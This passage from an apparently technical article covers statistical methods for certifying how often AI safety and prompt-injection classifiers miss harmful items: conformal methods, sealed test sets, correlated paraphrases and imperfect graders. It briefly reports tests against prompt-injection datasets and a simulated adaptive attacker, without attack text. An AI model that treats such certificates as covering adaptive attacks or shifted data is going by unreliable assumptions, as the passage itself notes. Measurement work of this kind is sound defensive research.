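CRISP checks each prompt with Guess-and-Check, a form of reusable holdout from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). It computes an upper bound from the training items and rejects the prompt if that bound exceeds the target, without using the certification set. Otherwise it computes a second bound from the certification items. If the training bound is the higher of the two, CRISP uses it, and the certification set reveals only that the check succeeded. If not, the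 check fails and returns a rounded certification result with a safety margin. Every check and failure makes later bounds stricter, so that the chances of error over all possible histories add up to at most 10 percent. The search ends early if the failures exhaust the available precision.

The main comparison had 12 settings, which combined two datasets (BIPIA and Deepset), two language models, and target miss rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12, while CPS certified none in four, three of which had the 10 percent target. Every certified prompt had a miss rate at or below its target on the final test. So did the prompts for the other two datasets, which Jawad and colleagues tried only at 30 percent.

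CRISP's certificates sometimes came with more false alarms. On BIPIA with a 10 percent target and the older model, gpt-4o-mini, CRISP's prompt missed 2 percent of attacks but allowed only 58 percent of harmless items, while the CPS prompt missed 6 percent and allowed 84 percent. With the newer gpt-5.4-mini, CPS found no prompt that could be certified at that target, while CRISP's prompt missed 1 percent and allowed 78 percent. In a separate run on BIPIA with a 20 percent target, one rewrite was enough to get a certificate. The share of harmless items allowed then rose from 50 percent after one round to 83 percent after ten, and 30 further rounds changed nothing.

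A single final test can't show that a procedure errs at most 10 percent of the time, so Jawad and colleagues also redivided the BIPIA data 50 times and ran CRISP on each division. It certified a prompt 49 times with the 20 percent target and all 50 times with the 30 percent target. Every certified prompt met its target on the final test. These results give the guarantee less support than they appear to, because the divisions drew on the same pool of about 1,500 attacks and so overlapped. The miss rates on the final tests also averaged only 9 percent for the 20 percent target and 15 percent for the 30 percent target, too far below the targets to test the guarantee near its limit.

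The certificate assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the certification items, and a new mix of attacks or a new version of the underlying model can invalidate it. Jawad and colleagues also warn that small certification sets make the bounds very cautious, and that the certificate doesn't cover attackers who adapt. In a separate check, a simulated attacker could try up to 100 variants of each of 30 attacks, and an attack succeeded if any variant got through. The prompt certified for a 10 percent target let through at most 7 percent of these attacks, while a prompt from an ordinary optimizer let through 80 percent.

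Targets of 10 to 30 percent are far above the 1 percent in the running example. With 20 candidates, the two small datasets could not have supported a 1 percent claim even if a prompt had missed nothing. The two large ones could have, but only for a prompt that missed at most one of roughly 900 attacks. The lowest miss rate in any of the final tests was about 1 percent, and even a true rate of exactly 1 percent would be too high to certify. The main obstacle to certifying these classifiers at 1 percent is therefore the quality of their prompts, which more test cases alone would not improve.

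### A sealed test set

The simplest alternative is to keep a second set of harmful items that nobody uses until the classifier is final. With 299 new cases and no misses allowed, the ordinary exact bound applies. It doesn't matter how many versions the developer tried or how closely they studied the old misses, because none of that work used the new cases.

Each test needs another 299 independently drawn and correctly labelled items, and the set can be used only once. If the classifier fails, the developer can study the misses, but the next version needs a new set. *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) objects that collecting a new set at every step usually takes a huge number of items. In the running example, 20 attempts with a total error chance of 5 percent would need 597 new cases each, or 11,940 in all. If the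 developer receives only pass-or-fail feedback, one set reused for all 20 attempts needs at most 1,678 cases.

If the candidates are fixed in advance, keeping a sealed set can also be less efficient than testing every candidate on every case. Suppose a developer has 597 cases and 20 candidates, one of which misses 0.1 percent of harmful items while the others miss 1 percent, with unrelated misses. Testing all 20 on all 597 cases with the Bonferroni correction certifies the good one 55 percent of the time. Using 298 cases to pick the candidate with the fewest misses and the other 299 to test it certifies the good one only 37 percent of the time. A sealed set is worth keeping when the developer wants to learn from individual misses, which is usually how classifiers improve.

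A small sealed test set can show whether tuning has helped at all, but it can't show that a classifier meets a strict miss-rate target. Hu and Tang found that when they scored the first and latest instructions on 64 unused items, the estimated gain was no longer overstated on average, but single estimates were still off by about 6 percentage points.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes freezing a shortlist of candidates when tuning ends and evaluating it on separate items. The method repeatedly splits those items, using one part to decide how much weight each candidate gets and the other to score the result. This estimates how well the shortlist and the selection rule perform together, and the interval around the estimate relies on a large-sample approximation. A developer would still need an exact test of the classifier it deploys, because a certificate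 concerns that one classifier and such approximations are unreliable when misses are rare.

Outsiders can't tell from a clean result whether the test set was new or had already guided 20 repairs. The FDA recommends that makers of software that marks suspicious areas on medical scans submit a history of how they collected and used their training and test data. A similar record for a safety classifier would state how many versions the developer ran on the test cases and what the developer learned from each run. Readers need this information to choose a row in the table of possible versions.

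## Conformal guarantees for setting the blocking threshold

The tests described so far apply to a classifier whose threshold is already fixed. If the classifier gives each item a continuous score, the developer can instead use one set of labelled harmful items both to choose the threshold and to get a guarantee about the miss rate. The usual method is conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed from the late 1990s. It uses only the rank order of the scores.

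### From ranked scores to a threshold

The developer freezes the classifier and then draws a calibration set of n harmful items that played no part in training it. The developer sorts the items' scores and sets the threshold at the rth lowest, so the classifier misses r − 1 of these items.

If another harmful item comes from the same population as the n calibration items, the n + 1 items are exchangeable, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. The new item's score is therefore equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. It falls below the threshold in r of those places, so the chance of a miss is r/(n + 1).

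With 99 calibration items and the threshold at the lowest score, the chance of missing a new harmful item is 1 in 100. With fewer than 99, the method can guarantee a 1 percent miss rate only by blocking everything. This version of the method is called split conformal prediction because it keeps the calibration items separate from the training data. The guarantee holds even for a classifier that assigns scores at random, though that classifier would block about 99 percent of harmless items.

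### Why 99 items are not enough for a certificate

The 1 percent is an average over both the calibration set and the next item, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) points out. A developer usually calibrates once and keeps the threshold for months. The true miss rate of that threshold depends on which 99 items the developer drew.

To see how much it varies, give every harmful item a percentile, meaning the share of the harmful population that scores lower. The percentile of a randomly drawn item is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, whatever the shape of the score distribution. It is also the true miss rate of a threshold placed at that item's score. The true miss rate at the lowest of n scores is therefore the smallest of n such random numbers, and it exceeds p only if all n of them do:

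P(true miss rate > p) = (1 − p)^n

The true miss rate follows a Beta(1, n) distribution, whose average is 1/(n + 1). For n = 99, the average is 1 percent, but the chance that the true rate exceeds 1 percent is 0.99^99, or 37 percent. One calibration in twenty produces a threshold with a miss rate above 2.98 percent. For n = 299, the average is 0.33 percent and the chance of exceeding 1 percent is 0.99^299, or 4.95 percent, the same as in the zero-miss test.

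The match with the exact tests holds for every rank. If the threshold is the rth lowest of n scores, the true miss rate follows a Beta(r, n + 1 − r) distribution. The chance that this rate exceeds the target equals the chance that a classifier with a miss rate exactly at the target misses at most r − 1 of n cases. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proved this binomial condition and showed that it also follows from the classical theory of tolerance regions. The earlier test plans therefore still apply, and the developer can set the threshold at the lowest of 299 scores, the second lowest of 473 or the third lowest of 628.

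Adding calibration items doesn't lower the 37 percent if the developer keeps using the average rule, because that rule raises the threshold as the set grows.

| Calibration items | Threshold at | Average true miss rate | Chance that it exceeds 1 percent | Rate exceeded in one calibration in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | lowest score | 1% | 37% | 2.98% |
| 199 | 2nd lowest | 1% | 41% | 2.36% |
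| 999 | 10th lowest | 1% | 46% | 1.57% |
| 9,999 | 100th lowest | 1% | 49% | 1.17% |

A larger calibration set only limits how far above the target the true rate is likely to be. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration items for most purposes, because with a 10 percent target the true error rate then usually lies between 8 and 12 percent. The spread is much wider relative to a 1 percent target. A developer with 999 items who wants less than a 5 percent chance that the true rate exceeds 1 percent has to set the threshold at the fifth lowest score instead of the tenth.

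The average guarantee is still useful to a developer who recalibrates every week on fresh items and cares about the year's total, since good and bad weeks offset each other. It doesn't suit a certificate for one threshold because it permits frequent violations in individual deployments, which is also why Uddin and colleagues object to it.

Even a threshold that meets the stronger guarantee can fail an outside audit. Suppose an auditor draws 299 new harmful items and allows no misses. A threshold set at the lowest of the developer's 299 scores passes only if the lowest of all 598 scores is in the developer's set, which happens half the time. With 99 calibration items, the chance of passing falls to 99/398, or 25 percent. For a 90 percent chance, the developer needs 2,691 calibration items. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) likewise notes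 that a finite test set adds its own random variation to that of the calibration set.

### Four methods and what they promise

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the average guarantee from yes-or-no misses to graded losses, such as the share of harmful passages in a long document that a filter lets through. Let R be the average loss on the calibration items at some threshold, and B the largest possible loss. The developer uses the highest threshold that satisfies

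n/(n + 1) × R + B/(n + 1) ≤ p*

The rule in effect adds one imaginary item with the worst possible loss. For k plain misses, the rule becomes (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ p*, which is ordinary conformal prediction.

The proof starts with a hypothetical developer who can see the next item's loss and picks the highest threshold at which the average loss over all n + 1 items is at most p*. By exchangeability, the next item is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss is at most p*. The real rule replaces the unseen loss with B, so its threshold is never higher than the hypothetical one. Its expected loss is therefore also at most p*, provided that lowering the threshold never increases the loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B.

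In one of their experiments, software marked growths in images of the gut, and the loss was the share of each growth that it missed. With 1,000 calibration images and a 10 percent target, the loss averaged 9.87 percent over 1,000 random splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results were roughly bell-shaped, the loss exceeded 10 percent in about 45 percent of the splits. Some of the variation between splits came from measuring the loss on only 781 images.

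*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) shows how to improve on any valid rule of this kind using e-values, which underlie betting tests. There is little room for improvement for plain misses with continuous scores, because the average miss rate is already exactly r/(n + 1).

In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) give a high-probability guarantee that the chosen threshold's true loss is within the target in, for example, at least 95 percent of calibrations. They compute an upper confidence bound on the loss at each threshold, then choose the highest threshold for which that bound, and the bound at every lower threshold, is below the target. For yes-or-no losses, they advise always using the exact binomial bound. A simpler bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, included only as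 an illustration, would require 14,979 items without a miss instead of 299.

The developer is in effect testing hundreds of thresholds on the same items, but needs no correction like the one for 20 candidate classifiers, because raising the threshold can only add misses. The procedure goes wrong only if it selects a threshold beyond the point where the true miss rate first becomes too high. That can happen only if the bound at that one point is too low, which has at most a 5 percent chance.

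*Learn then Test* (2021) covers settings that have no such order. For example, a developer might set one threshold for requests and another for answers, or choose among prompts, as Jawad and colleagues did. The method tests the hypothesis that each setting violates the target, and corrects for the number of tests. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for AI-written medical summaries, uses conformal risk control for its single hallucination threshold and Learn then Test for omissions, which depend on two settings.

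The correction can weaken the guarantee substantially. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters false claims out of answers about images, has 400 calibration prompts and up to 20,000 candidate thresholds. Its loss is the share of false claims among those the filter keeps. Testing each threshold separately, with a 10 percent target for the loss and a 10 percent chance of error, guarantees only that the loss is at most 17 percent when all the thresholds are considered together. A stricter filter can raise the loss by removing a true claim, so the thresholds can't be ranked in advance from safest to least safe.

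*CARE* tests its settings in a fixed sequence so that it doesn't have to divide the error allowance among them. A valid sequence starts with the setting most likely to pass and stops at the first failure. Uddin and colleagues appeal to this principle but start at the other end, with the most permissive threshold, and continue after each failure until one passes. Each additional test is another chance to pass by luck, so the error limit they state doesn't follow.

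| Method | Promise for a 1 percent target | Main conditions | Fewest calibration items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction | Misses average at most 1% over repeated calibrations | Exchangeable items | 99 |
| Conformal risk control | The same, for graded losses up to 1 | Exchangeable items, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss | 99 |
| Risk-controlling prediction sets | True rate at most 1% in 95% of calibrations | Independent draws, and a stricter threshold never increases the loss | 299 |
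| Learn-then-test, 20 settings | The same, for every setting it certifies | Independent draws, and settings chosen beforehand | 597 |

### The price in false alarms

A threshold at the lowest calibration score never misses a calibration item, so the only observed difference between two classifiers calibrated this way is how many harmless items they block. Ivrissimtzis, Houliston and colleagues (2024) propose using this difference to measure performance in *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*. Their example is software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills, where taking a minor for an adult is a legal problem, while flagging an adult only takes up some staff time.

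A simulation added random errors with a standard deviation of three years to people's real ages. It then set the age limit just high enough to flag every minor in the test.

| Minors in the test | Age limit that flags them all | Adults aged 18 to 50 flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 23.4 | 17.9% |
| 600 | 26.9 | 28.7% |
| 1,500 | 25.1 | 23.4% |

Each test used a new random sample, and one outlier made the limit higher with 600 minors than with 1,500. The usual remedy is to allow a few misses. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues prefer to improve the test set, because readers can't tell whether an allowance means that misses are worth trading for fewer false alarms or that some test items are bad.

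With a larger random sample, however, a developer can allow some misses without losing confidence and will usually block fewer harmless items. Suppose harmful and harmless scores follow normal distributions with equal standard deviations and means four standard deviations apart. A threshold with a true miss rate of exactly 1 percent then blocks 4.7 percent of harmless items. Setting the threshold at the lowest of 299 harmful scores typically blocks about 12 percent, at the third lowest of 628 about 8.6 percent, and at the 13th lowest of 1,941 about 6.5 percent.

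Ivrissimtzis and colleagues also warn that choosing the threshold after the test could make a system look more reliable than it is. By the beta calculation, the 5 percent limit still holds for randomly drawn items. But a poor classifier that would fail the test with a preset threshold always gets a certificate when the threshold is chosen afterwards, possibly at a threshold that blocks half of all harmless traffic. The developer therefore has to report the false-alarm rate as well. Harmless items are not used to choose the threshold, so the ordinary exact bound applies to the false alarms among them.

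### Uses with language models

Recent applications of conformal methods to language models often bound something other than the miss rate. For example, *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) applies conformal risk control to language models that serve competing objectives, and bounds the average of a chosen safety measure without access to the models' internals.

*CORA* (2026) uses the same method to decide which actions an AI agent may carry out on a phone. It counts a loss when an action is both harmful and allowed, and averages over all proposed actions. A 1 percent target therefore lets the system miss half of the harmful actions if they make up 2 percent of proposals, and all of them if they make up 1 percent. *CORA* describes its 1 percent setting as ensuring that no more than 1 percent of autonomous actions are harmful, but the formula also counts blocked actions in the total. A system that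 blocks half of all actions could meet the target while 2 percent of the actions it carries out are harmful. Calibrating on harmful items alone avoids both problems.

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) calibrated email filters on 2,000 legitimate emails to keep the false-alarm rate at or below 1 percent, but did not control the miss rate. They compared BERT, a small trained model, with two general language models that they asked for the probability that each email was malicious. The test set had 3,911 legitimate emails and 4,080 phishing or spam emails. The ordinary thresholds in the table came from a separate validation set.

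| Model | Distinct scores | False alarms, ordinary threshold | False alarms, conformal | Bad emails caught, ordinary threshold | Bad emails caught, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1,176 | 0.8% | 0.6% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 1.5% | 0.1% | 88.7% | 56.4% |

All three conformal thresholds met the target, but the comparison probably makes the conformal method look better than it is. A filter with a 4 percent false-alarm rate would flag about 68 of the 1,705 legitimate validation emails, while the target allows 17. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap, so the ordinary method may have mishandled emails tied at the threshold.

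Bista and colleagues also varied the size of the calibration set for BERT. The false alarm rate averaged 0.6 percent at every size, but its standard deviation was 0.6 percentage points with 100 emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. The false alarm rate after a single calibration on 100 emails could therefore easily exceed the target.

### Tied and yes-or-no scores

Language models often give round scores such as 0.9, so many items tie. If the classifier blocks everything at or above the threshold, ties can only lower the miss rate, and the guarantee holds. But the threshold can move only from one shared score to the next, and each step down may block many more harmless items. In the email study, GPT-4o's results were identical for every target from 0.1 to 1 percent because no usable score lay in between.

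Bista and colleagues tried two remedies. Breaking ties at random raised the share of bad emails that GPT-4o caught from 56.4 to 80.0 percent, with 1.1 percent false alarms, but 17.2 percent of the decisions then depended on a random number. The other was to run GPT-4o with some randomness and average the scores. Using three runs instead of one raised the number of distinct scores from 33 to 105 and the share caught from 28.5 to 73.2 percent, with false alarms steady at about 0.5 percent. Averaging gives repeatable decisions only if the system stores the averaged scores, and it triples the cost.

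If a classifier answers only yes or no, the only choices are to use it as it is or to block everything, so conformal calibration amounts to an ordinary test of a fixed classifier. Jawad and colleagues searched over prompts because of this limit. They note that Anthropic's interface for Claude doesn't return the probabilities behind an answer, and that OpenAI's reasoning models don't support requests for them.

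### What "distribution-free" leaves out

These guarantees are called distribution-free because they assume nothing about the shape of the score distribution. They still assume that calibration items and future items come from the same distribution. The high-probability guarantees also assume independent draws, while guarantees that hold only on average need just exchangeability. The training data can come from anywhere, as Bates and colleagues point out, but the classifier must not have learned from the calibration items, or it would score them better than new items.

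Ordinary differences between data sources can break the guarantee. Bista and colleagues calibrated BERT on legitimate emails from the company Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a public spam-filtering collection. The false alarm rate was 2.1 percent, compared with 1.1 percent when both sets came from SpamAssassin. GPT-4o, calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron, had a rate of 1.7 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1 percent in both directions, so the effect depends on the classifier as well as the data.

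Strict targets are especially easy to miss when future items differ from the calibration data. If 2 percent of future harmful items are of a new kind that always gets through, an average miss rate of 1 percent rises to about 3 percent. With a 20 percent target, the same change would hardly matter. Attackers who adapt to the classifier break exchangeability deliberately.

### Guarantees for each kind of harm

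An overall miss rate of 1 percent can hide a category that the classifier misses completely, as long as that category makes up no more than 1 percent of harmful items. Vovk addresses this by calibrating each category separately. With ten categories, the average guarantee then takes at least 990 items, and the 95 percent guarantee for each category takes 2,990. A single 95 percent guarantee that covers all ten at once takes 5,280, because each category is allowed a tenth of the 5 percent chance of failure.

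Separate thresholds work only if the system can tell which category a request would belong to before deciding whether to block it. If it can't, the developer can apply the lowest of the ten thresholds to every request. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this keeps the average loss in every category within its target. However, the hardest category then determines the false-alarm rate for all traffic.

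Nobody can extend this to a guarantee for each individual text. Vovk proved that a method with a 1 percent limit for every possible input would have to include each label at least 99 percent of the time for almost any new input. A safety classifier would therefore have to block nearly every new text, including harmless ones.

### Calibrating for a known shift

If the mix of harmful items changes in a known way, the developer can give more weight to calibration items that have become more common. Each weight is the item's probability in the new population divided by its probability in the old one. Suppose half the calibration items are scams and half are about weapons, but 90 percent of future harmful items will be scams. A scam then gets a weight of 1.8 and a weapons item 0.2.

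The weighted rule counts the next item as a miss, using that item's weight. If the item is a scam, its weight must be at most 1 percent of the total, so even the average guarantee needs about 180 calibration items instead of 99.

Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the weighted method works if the weights are known and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. The method can't account for a kind of item missing from the calibration set, because there are no examples of it to weight more heavily. The researchers mention estimating unknown weights from unlabelled new data, but for a miss rate the developer needs the new mix of harmful items, and unlabelled traffic doesn't show which items are harmful.

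For gradual drift, *A Gentle Introduction* describes using only recent items or reducing the weight of older ones, for example by 1 percent with each new item. The loss of coverage then depends on how far each calibration item's distribution is from the current one, which nobody knows exactly. The suggested decay is also too fast for a 1 percent target. The calibration weights are 0.99, 0.99², 0.99³ and so on, and their sum stays below 99 however many items the developer collects. The next item has a weight of 1, so it always has more than 1 percent of the total weight, and only a threshold that blocks everything satisfies the rule.

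## Correlated test cases and wrong labels

Exact bounds, sequential tests and the 95 percent conformal guarantees all assume that the test cases are independent and correctly labelled. Real test suites often break the first assumption because harmful prompts are expensive to write. Developers turn a few prompts into many by putting different topics into one template or by having a language model paraphrase each prompt. A classifier that catches one version will usually catch the others too, so each additional version provides less information than a new prompt would.

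Suppose a developer writes 100 harmful requests and turns each into ten paraphrases. If the classifier always treats all ten alike, the 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as 100 independent ones. If it misses none of them, the upper bound on its miss rate is 2.95 percent, rather than the 0.30 percent that 1,000 independent prompts would give.

### The design effect

Real groups of prompts are usually less alike than that. Statisticians describe the likeness by the intra-cluster correlation ρ. It is 0 if results within a group are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. With m items in each group, correlation multiplies the variance of the observed miss rate by the design effect:

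design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The 1 is the item's own variance, and each of the other m − 1 items in its group adds ρ. Dividing the number of cases by the design effect gives the effective sample size. Kaur gives two examples with a correlation of 0.1. Groups of 10 have a design effect of 1.9, so 1,000 prompts count as about 526 independent prompts. Groups of 25 have a design effect of 3.4, so 1,000 prompts count as about 294, slightly fewer than the 299 the running example needs.

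A correlation of ρ = 0.1 between misses in the same group has a large effect when misses are rare. If a classifier misses p = 1 percent of prompts overall and has missed one prompt in a group, its chance of missing any other prompt in that group is p + ρ(1 − p), or 10.9 percent.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors with and without a correction for groups, using Anthropic models on three public tests. Squaring the ratio of the corrected standard error to the uncorrected one gives the design effect.

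| Test | Questions | Groups | Ratio of standard errors | Design effect | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | 9.3 | about 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | 3.5 | about 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | 1.2 | about 2,890 |

MGSM is the closest to a suite of paraphrases, because it has the same 250 problems in each of ten languages. But these tests measure ability, and a safety classifier's misses could be more or less correlated than a model's wrong answers.

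### Several samples from one prompt

When a classifier screens a model's answers, test cases can also be grouped by prompt, because the tester can ask the model the same question many times and run every answer through the classifier. As the number of answers grows, the effective sample size per prompt approaches 1/ρ. If the correlation ρ is 0.1, one prompt can never count as more than ten independent cases. Miller gives an example in which questions range evenly from impossible to trivial, and ρ is one third. Two answers per question then cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but more answers can never cut it by more than two thirds.

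Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported 4 failures among 328 prompts with five responses each, a rate of 1.2 percent per prompt. Kaur gives an exact two-sided interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for this rate. The card did not report the rate per response, but if one harmful response was enough for a prompt to count as a failure, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, or 0.24 to 1.22 percent.

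According to the card, about half the responses to one of the flagged prompts were harmful. That is far above the overall rate, so responses to the same prompt were clearly correlated, and the 1,640 responses could not have been treated as independent cases even if every harmful one had been counted. A drawback of the rate per prompt is that it rises with the number of samples per prompt. A prompt that produces a harmful response 1 percent of the time gets flagged in 4.9 percent of tests with five samples and in 63 percent of tests with a hundred.

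### Bounds for grouped cases

Kaur describes putting the effective sample size into the exact binomial formula as a first-order heuristic. The design effect describes only the variance of the miss rate, while an exact bound requires the probability of each possible number of misses. The formula also requires a whole number of independent trials, and the effective sample size here is 526.3.

The probability of a run without misses depends on how the misses cluster, even for a fixed correlation ρ. For example, suppose the prompts come in groups of 10, ρ is 0.1 and the true miss rate is 1 percent. If a tenth of the groups always give the same result for all ten prompts and the prompts in the other groups are independent, 330 prompts without a miss are enough to limit the probability of false certification to 5 percent. If nearly all misses come in pairs, 580 are needed. The effective sample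 size calculation gives 570, so for runs without misses it is usually too cautious and occasionally slightly too lenient.

A beta-binomial model gives each group its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution with parameters a = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and b = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. In the same example, a is 0.09 and b is 8.91, so most groups have a miss rate close to zero and a few have a high one. The probability that a group of m prompts has no miss is the product of (b + i)/(a + b + i) for i from 0 to m − 1. For ten prompts this is 93.2 percent, compared with 90.4 percent if they were independent. A classifier with a 1 percent miss rate has no misses in 43 such groups 4.9 percent of the time, so the test needs 430 prompts.

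| Method, for a 1 percent target and ρ = 0.1 | Clean prompts, groups of 10 | Clean prompts, groups of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the groups | 299 | 299 |
| Beta-binomial | 430 | 625 |
| Effective sample size | 570 | 1,025 |
| Each group as one test case, for any ρ | 2,990 | 7,475 |

Under the beta-binomial model, a tester who ignored the groups and ran 300 prompts would have a 12 percent chance of falsely certifying a classifier with a 1 percent miss rate if each group had 10 prompts, and a 23 percent chance if each had 25.

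All of this requires a value for ρ, which can't be estimated from a run without misses because every result is the same. The tester has to take it from earlier tests in which the suite produced misses, or assume a high value. Group-corrected standard errors don't help either, since they are zero when there are no misses. In simulations, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found that neither ordinary nor group-corrected normal intervals had the right coverage on small grouped test sets. They recommend a Bayesian model in which each group again has its own rate and the correlation has a prior. The prior in their simulations puts half its weight on correlations above about 0.59. After a run without misses, the choice of prior would largely determine the bound, which is a drawback for a certificate.

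The method in the last row of the table avoids the problem. The tester draws groups at random, counts a group as missed if the classifier lets through any of its prompts, and applies the ordinary exact bound to groups instead of prompts. If the groups are of equal size, the miss rate over prompts can't exceed the share of groups with a miss, so 299 groups without a miss certify both at 1 percent. But one randomly chosen prompt from each of those 299 groups would support the same claim about prompts. A developer with money for more test cases should therefore spend it on new templates before new paraphrases.

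### When the grader is wrong

Many tests also need a grader to judge whether an item that got past the classifier was really harmful. They need one, for example, when an automated attacker writes the requests or when the classifier screens a model's answers. The grader is sometimes a person but more often another language model, and it can label a harmless item harmful or a harmful item harmless.

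Suppose the labeling process catches only 70 percent of true misses. A classifier with a true miss rate of 1 percent then has a recorded rate of 0.7 percent, so the number of cases in a clean run, n, must satisfy 0.993^n ≤ 0.05. That takes 427 cases instead of 299. A tester who stopped at 299 would falsely certify this classifier 12 percent of the time.

A grader can also report misses that didn't happen. If it does so in 0.5 percent of cases, a perfect classifier has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 299 cases without a recorded miss. These errors don't cause false certification, and they are easy to fix because a person can recheck the few reported misses. Finding the misses that the grader overlooked takes more work, because a person also has to recheck the hundreds of cases it passed.

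The figure of 427 cases holds only if the tester knows that the grader notices exactly 70 percent of misses. More likely, the 70 percent is an estimate from a trial in which the grader noticed 35 of 50 known misses. One safe method is to split the 5 percent allowance in half, using one half for a lower bound on the share noticed, which is 55 percent here, and the other for the recorded misses. The clean run then needs about 665 cases. The run would need about 560 if the grader had noticed 350 of 500 known misses.

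The known misses also have to resemble the ones this classifier makes. If the classifier and the grader are similar language models, a harmful item subtle enough to get past the classifier may well get past the grader too. A grader that detects 95 percent of ordinary harmful items could therefore detect far fewer of the ones the classifier misses.

### Correcting the miss rate

When there are some recorded misses, the tester can correct the rate for both kinds of error. Let s be the share of true misses that the grader notices and f the share of other cases that it wrongly reports as misses. The recorded miss rate is then sp + f(1 − p), and solving for p gives a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening:

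p = (recorded miss rate − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the grader records 85 misses in 10,000 cases, with s at 70 percent and f at 0.5 percent. The corrected miss rate is (0.85 − 0.5)/0.695, or about 0.50 percent. More than half of the recorded misses are false reports, so a small error in f would change the corrected rate a lot. With no recorded misses, the formula gives a negative rate.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty about s and f. The next table applies the paper's large-sample variance formula to the example, without the small-sample adjustments, and assumes that people checked the grader on 50 true misses and 1,000 other cases. The bounds are rough because the estimate of f is based on only five false reports.

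| Machine-graded cases | Knowledge of s and f | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | exact | 0.72% |
| 10,000 | from 1,050 human checks | 1.08% |
| unlimited | from 1,050 human checks | 1.03% |

The classifier would pass if the tester knew the grader's error rates exactly, but with error rates estimated from 1,050 checks, it fails even if the tester grades a billion cases. A direct test would have achieved about as much with the same amount of human work, since the plan with 1,049 cases and five misses allowed passes a classifier with a 0.5 percent miss rate 57 percent of the time. Finding the 50 true misses could also take more work than everything else, because at that miss rate people would have to go through about 10,000 randomly chosen cases.

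Lee and colleagues calculate that a grader with s of 90 percent and f of 30 percent needs about 200 human labels to give an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, if the recorded rate is 30 percent and machine grading is unlimited. A 10-point interval is ten times as wide as the distance from zero to a 1 percent target. They also compared machine grading with this correction to a direct estimate from the same human labels. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, corrected machine grading was not better with any of the seven language models they tried as graders. On AlpacaEval, an easier task for the grader, it was better with GPT-4.1-mini.

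In a related approach, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's two error rates into the estimate and can let them vary by type of output.

Correlated cases and grader errors can occur in the same test. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, for 65,704 pairs. People had labelled 164 pairs, and the model was right on 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 others. To get an interval that accounted for both problems, the researchers repeatedly redrew whole papers, with all their pairs, together with the two accuracy rates. This method works when the outcome being measured is common. The model's three false reports in 94 would be far too many for measuring a 1 percent miss rate, and the exact interval for that error rate runs from about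 0.7 to 9 percent. The method would also fail for a grader that made no errors on the labelled pairs, because every redraw would show a perfect grader.

The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates stay the same from one system to the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this with language models grading exam answers. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by s − f, so a low value magnifies every other error. For one grader, Gemma 4 31B, s − f was 0.64 and 0.67 on two models' mathematics answers, but 0.18 and 0.53 on their biology answers. In biology, using one set of error rates for both models could rank the worse model higher with apparent confidence. Repairing a classifier changes which misses remain, so the developer should measure the grader's error rates again afterwards.

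### Prediction-powered inference

A second family of corrections, prediction-powered inference, works without estimating s and f. The grader labels every case, and people label a random sample of them. The tester takes the grader's miss rate over all the cases and adds the average difference between the human and grader labels in the sample. If the grader records misses in 0.7 percent of all cases, and the human miss rate in the sample is 0.3 percentage points higher than the grader's, the estimate is 1.0 percent. A refined version, PPI++, gives the grader's labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones.

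Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. They then tested both methods on three sets of 414 to 494 human votes between chatbots. They used 10 percent of the votes as the human-checked sample and computed 90 percent intervals for the share of votes that one chatbot won.

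| Method | Average width of the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected machine grades | not comparable | as low as 0% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.76 to 0.96 | 100% |
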